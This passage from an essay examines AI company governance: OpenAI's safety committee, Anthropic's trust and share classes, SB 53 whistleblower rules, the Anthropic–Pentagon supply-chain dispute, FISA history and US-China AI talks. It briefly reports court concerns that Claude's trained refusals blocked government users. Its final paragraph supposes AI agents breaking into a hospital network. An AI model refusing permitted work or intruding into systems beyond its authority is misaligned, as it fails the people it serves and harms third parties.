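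- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information that directors get, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the final terms).
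- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that they reserved the right to go to court in a dispute.

The committee can hold back one model without removing the chief executive, so its power is easier to use than the board's power to fire him, which the board tried in 2023. Parliament similarly found it safer to force out a minister than to depose the king. The attorneys general also give the arrangement some outside backing, so OpenAI can't quietly rewrite it as it could a safety framework.

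But most of the nonprofit's directors may still sit on the company's board, which leaves them supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit has made only one clear attempt to overrule the chief executive, and it lasted four days.

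The duty to consider only the mission also depends on how the mission is worded. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. A director who wanted to release a risky model could argue that people would benefit from having it sooner. The conditions might also change. An academic who studied both companies' structures told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify them.

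Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk said he would appeal. For now, the attorneys general are better placed than a former donor to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

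### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but an outside trust chooses much of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They are supposed to make sure Anthropic balances profit against the interests of everyone its technology affects. They do not run the company, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

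NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, the trustees would first have to learn about it, then persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them. Those directors would have to outvote the rest of the board and order management to stop the release, and the staff would have to follow that order. The trust has a right to advance notice of some major corporate changes, but notice alone doesn't let it block them.

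When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it divided them into five classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds each class.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
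| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The listing gave outside investors little control, because they could own most of the company and still lose every general vote to the founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. The share lapses after a long transition if fewer than three eligible founders remain.

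The founders also have some influence over the trust's majority. The trust chooses three of the seven directors directly, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Such committees must usually be independent, but the trust's control exempts Anthropic from that rule, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If the founders opposed the trust, it could be sure of only three of the seven votes.

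A vacancy had already weakened the trust's majority before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had four seats in early October, one of them empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. After finding no such provision for stockholders in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, loops concluded that it must be in the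 trust agreement, which was not public.

The share sale seems to have moved much of this power from investors to insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, the same kind of alliance at Anthropic has a formal way to defeat the trust.

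There is a case for this arrangement, since Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than a typical shareholder does, and five trustees can make a bad decision too. But a founder who wants to release a model and employees whose savings are in Anthropic shares could all lose money from a delay. The trustees have no such stake, so they would be useful when a delay is in question, but the others could overrule them in those same cases.

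Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have overruled management. It may have had no reason to, or it may have changed decisions in private. Its majority on the board is also recent. Anthropic announced in April 2026, when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, that directors appointed by the trust were now in the majority. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause. The policy in force at the time required the board to consult the trust about changes, but not to get its consent.

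Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its directors include Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who know how to run large companies but are not AI safety researchers. They could ask hard questions, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, which should help with that.

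### Employees who leave or speak out

Employees have the most power when many of them want the same thing. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. A company can more easily withstand one person's departure, which also removes someone who might have objected next time.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team, which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Within two weeks the company set up a safety committee, the forerunner of the one Kolter leads, although it at first included Altman. Leike's criticism may have led the company to set up the committee sooner.

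OpenAI had also told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped this demand the same month, after the press exposed it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter asking companies to abandon such agreements and let staff take concerns to regulators and the public. Two years later, employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Such letters can make a concern harder for executives to ignore, but companies don't have to comply.

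### The limits of whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly share the reports with their officers and directors, which could give a board information that managers might prefer to withhold.

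Legislators narrowed these protections late in the process. An earlier draft covered employees and contractors generally, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that many insiders remain vulnerable to retaliation. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

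Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages. An employee who lost her career for reporting a danger might therefore face an expensive lawsuit and recover little money.

Employees outside the safety team still have some legal protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older California law protects workers in every industry who report to the government, or to someone with authority over them, what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. *More on SB 53* calls these existing protections significant and warns that SB 53's new ones have serious side effects.

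The difference matters most when a danger is legal. Suppose Larch stops testing Heron after a week, though its framework requires a month. An engineer on the sales team could report that as a breach of SB 53 and rely on the older law for protection. If Larch had first changed its framework to require only a week, she could still report a danger, but probably not a violation, and the older law might not protect her. A colleague on the safety team could still be protected, but only if the danger was severe enough.

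### What a usable veto would need

Suppose Larch now gives a safety committee the right to block Heron. Before Larch promises the model to customers, the committee needs test results from people who don't answer to the managers in charge of the release. Its members should own no Larch shares, and the chief executive should not be able to remove them. They should also be able to block Heron without dismissing the chief executive, because a committee whose only power was dismissal would hesitate to use it over one model.

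Someone then has to carry out the decision. Larch could agree with its cloud provider that Heron won't run for customers without the committee's approval, and make sure its largest investor has no right to release the model separately. The agreement would also have to cover use inside Larch, since blocking a release would not stop staff from using Heron to build its successor.

Larch can't easily keep its employees from leaving, because California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. To give them less reason to leave, it can tell them in advance which test results would stop a release and compensate them if a pause delays the sale of their shares, but a rival could still offer them more.

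An outside authority should be able to enforce the committee's decision if Larch ignores it, as the attorneys general could try to do for OpenAI's committee. It would also help if the committee had used its power before on something small. Staff who had seen it delay a minor update by two weeks and seen the company recover would be less likely to treat an order to stop Heron as a coup.

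## Can rules hold when the government wants the capability?

California could sue OpenAI because its attorney general wanted to restrain the company. A government may instead want to operate or buy the dangerous capability itself, and then it has to enforce the rule against its own agencies. American wiretapping law has dealt with this problem since 1978, so its record is much longer than AI's.

### The wiretapping law and the programme that ignored it

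In the mid-1970s a Senate committee found that American intelligence agencies had spied on their own citizens for decades. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had collected copies of millions of telegrams, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. An agency that wanted to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence generally needed an order from a special court that met in secret. To get one, the agency had to show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. An official who deliberately broke the law could go to prison for five years.

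In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without the court's orders. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. Congress still required an order, but a Justice Department lawyer argued in a secret opinion that the president's wartime powers overrode that requirement.

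The first resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the programme was illegal, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway. Comey and several others, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet records. As at OpenAI in 2023, the threat to leave worked because many people made it together. But in July the FISA court approved much the same collection on a different legal theory.

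The New York Times exposed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Nobody went to prison for the wiretapping. A federal judge ruled the programme illegal in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the people suing could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

The administration moved the programme under the FISA court in January 2007. When one of the court's judges read the law more narrowly than the administration wanted, the administration asked Congress for a new one. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in July 2008. Section 702 of the revised FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual order for each, even when an American is at the other end of the call.

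### What court review changed

Sceptics argue that the law changed to fit the practice. The executive branch broke a rule, carried on for more than a year after the press exposed it, and then obtained a rule it could follow. The 2008 law also shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help, which gave them less reason to refuse next time. One company, Qwest, had declined to hand over its customers' call records without a court order, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. The former chief executive later claimed that the government had withheld contracts in retaliation. He made that claim while defending himself against insider-trading charges, and a jury convicted him.

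But the 2008 law also added restraints. The government needed a court order to target an American abroad, which the 1978 law had not required. Every year the FISA court had to review the government's rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages. Agencies had to report to Congress, and Section 702 would expire unless Congress renewed it.

The court's review had several recorded effects:

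- In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year, and ruled part of its procedures unconstitutional. The NSA changed them and later deleted the affected data it had already collected.
- In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target. It had reported to the court that its analysts had broken the rules for searching this material, and the court had held up the yearly renewal.
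- The FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans almost 3 million times in the year to November 2021, and about 57,000 times two years later. The court had criticised improper searches, and the FBI had tightened its procedures. One hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the earlier searches, so the underlying fall was smaller than it looks.

These rules bound the NSA to some extent, since it would probably have preferred to keep what it gave up in 2011 and 2017. They changed how it ran the programme but did not end it. The FISA court approved roughly 34,000 applications for individual orders from 1979 to 2012 and rejected about a dozen. The court was less passive than those figures suggest, because the government often changes an application after the court's staff object. Over three months in 2013, the court counted substantial changes to about a quarter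 of applications.

The court also depended on the agencies to admit their mistakes, because judges could not order the NSA to delete data they didn't know about. Bates complained in 2011 that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years.

### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The executive has also clashed with a company that sold it AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military allowed offensive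 hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

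The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the argument was mostly about who should decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He treated this as a demand for a role in military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable case for the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

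"All lawful uses" is a weak limit because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, at least at first. From 2001 they secretly treated warrantless wiretapping as lawful, even though a statute appeared to forbid it. The law can also leave gaps. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine millions of such records into profiles of individuals.

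Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from military systems. He also said he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence. The second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, even though the first would label it a danger.

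Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

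### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
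| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| View of the motive | Punishment for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The whole justification was a four-page memo calling Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

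The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the Department had ample support for its decision under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a company's actions, whatever its reasons.

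The two courts also gave different weight to Anthropic's technical control. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once the Department has installed it. The company can't tell whether the military is following the terms of use. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that Anthropic could train its objections into a model before delivery. Both views could be right. The Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it, which should catch many refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual combat situation.

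Lin and the D.C. Circuit also interpreted one military operation differently. The circuit court cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use there. Lin noted that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised some question about it with a software supplier, but that nobody had identified any attempt to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Department he had no objection.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been thinking of threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The ruling also makes it riskier for other contractors to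 keep any safety limit that a military customer dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's products. Lin cited press reports that the NSA, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model in April.

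Anthropic has lost more by keeping these two limits than it is known to have lost by following its safety policy. It dropped its promise to pause in the same week as the ultimatum. The limits came from its terms of use, but its leaders still believed in them, so the dispute is better evidence of the leaders' conviction than that written rules can bind them. The dispute also suggests that contracts may be a poor way to restrain a state, since the government responded by punishing Anthropic and looking for another supplier.

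### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers and that none had raised the same concerns. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. Under the wording OpenAI published, the Department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the Department's policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that the Department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

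According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic was losing. But OpenAI's published limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the Department's policy. If the Department stops requiring human control in a situation where no law requires it, the limit no longer applies there.

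Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though only in a personal capacity, and OpenAI still supplied the Department. One company's refusal can deprive the military of a model for a few months, but the military would go without the capability only if every company with a comparable model refused.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The Department has had a published rule on these weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, a commander could decide where and when to release a group of drones and let them choose targets within that area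 without a person approving each strike.

The directive requires realistic testing, training for operators and legal review. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use:

1. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
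2. Before use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering.

Some weapons are exempt, including certain defences that a person supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

Directive 3000.09 is structured much like a company's safety framework. The Department wrote it, decides whether a weapon meets it, and can waive its main procedure or rewrite it. The under secretary for research and engineering is one of the officials who approve development, and Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic. The word "appropriate" in the directive leaves about as much room for interpretation as "sufficiently" does in OpenAI's framework.

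Congress has added a little outside oversight. The Department must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and must report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves. As under California's SB 53, it can give notice after the change has taken effect. But the rule may influence conduct as Karnofsky described at Anthropic, by giving lawyers and testers inside the Department a text to cite when a programme is being rushed.

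### Checks outside the executive

A president can weaken many of the bodies that oversee the executive branch from within. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate their own departments. He also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to function fully.

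Federal judges are harder to remove because they serve for life, but they can rule only when someone brings a case they are allowed to hear. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by a 5–4 vote because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Anthropic could show that the government had acted against it because the government had announced the punishment on social media. Judges also tend to defer to the military. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

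Congress can refuse funding, ban a practice or let a surveillance power expire. An expiry date gives it regular leverage, much as short grants of revenue gave Parliament leverage over William III, but Congress doesn't always use it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on a proposal to generally require the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages. The proposal failed, and Congress renewed the law without it.

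Journalists and their sources can tell judges and legislators what the executive has hidden. The New York Times did this in 2005, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, did so in 2013 when he revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The FISA court had been approving that programme in secret since 2006. Congress ended it in 2015. Both disclosures came years after the collection had begun, and sources risk prison for such disclosures.

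For autonomous weapons, the most reliable of these checks would be a statute that set limits the Department couldn't waive by itself and required it to report to Congress before a weapon's first use. A supplier's contract could add to that protection but couldn't replace it, because the Department can change suppliers much more easily than it can change a law.

### The United States and China

No court can compel governments to follow the rules they make with each other. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China,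 US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

As announced, the arrangement commits the two governments to talk. It doesn't limit what either may build, let either inspect the other, or set penalties. Xi and President Joe Biden had been more specific on one point in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could check that the other complied, though neither is known to have wanted AI to control that decision.

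The September announcement has produced few visible results. Trump and Xi met again in November, but the pledge reported from their summit was about nuclear war. Neither government had announced a limit on its own AI development by early December. The dialogue may have made progress in private, and two months is a short time for a negotiation between rivals.

The incident channel could be useful sooner, if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would create a similar problem, because the government with the most to explain would also have the most reason to stay silent. That government might also not know what had happened. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government would probably have to learn the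 details from the company.
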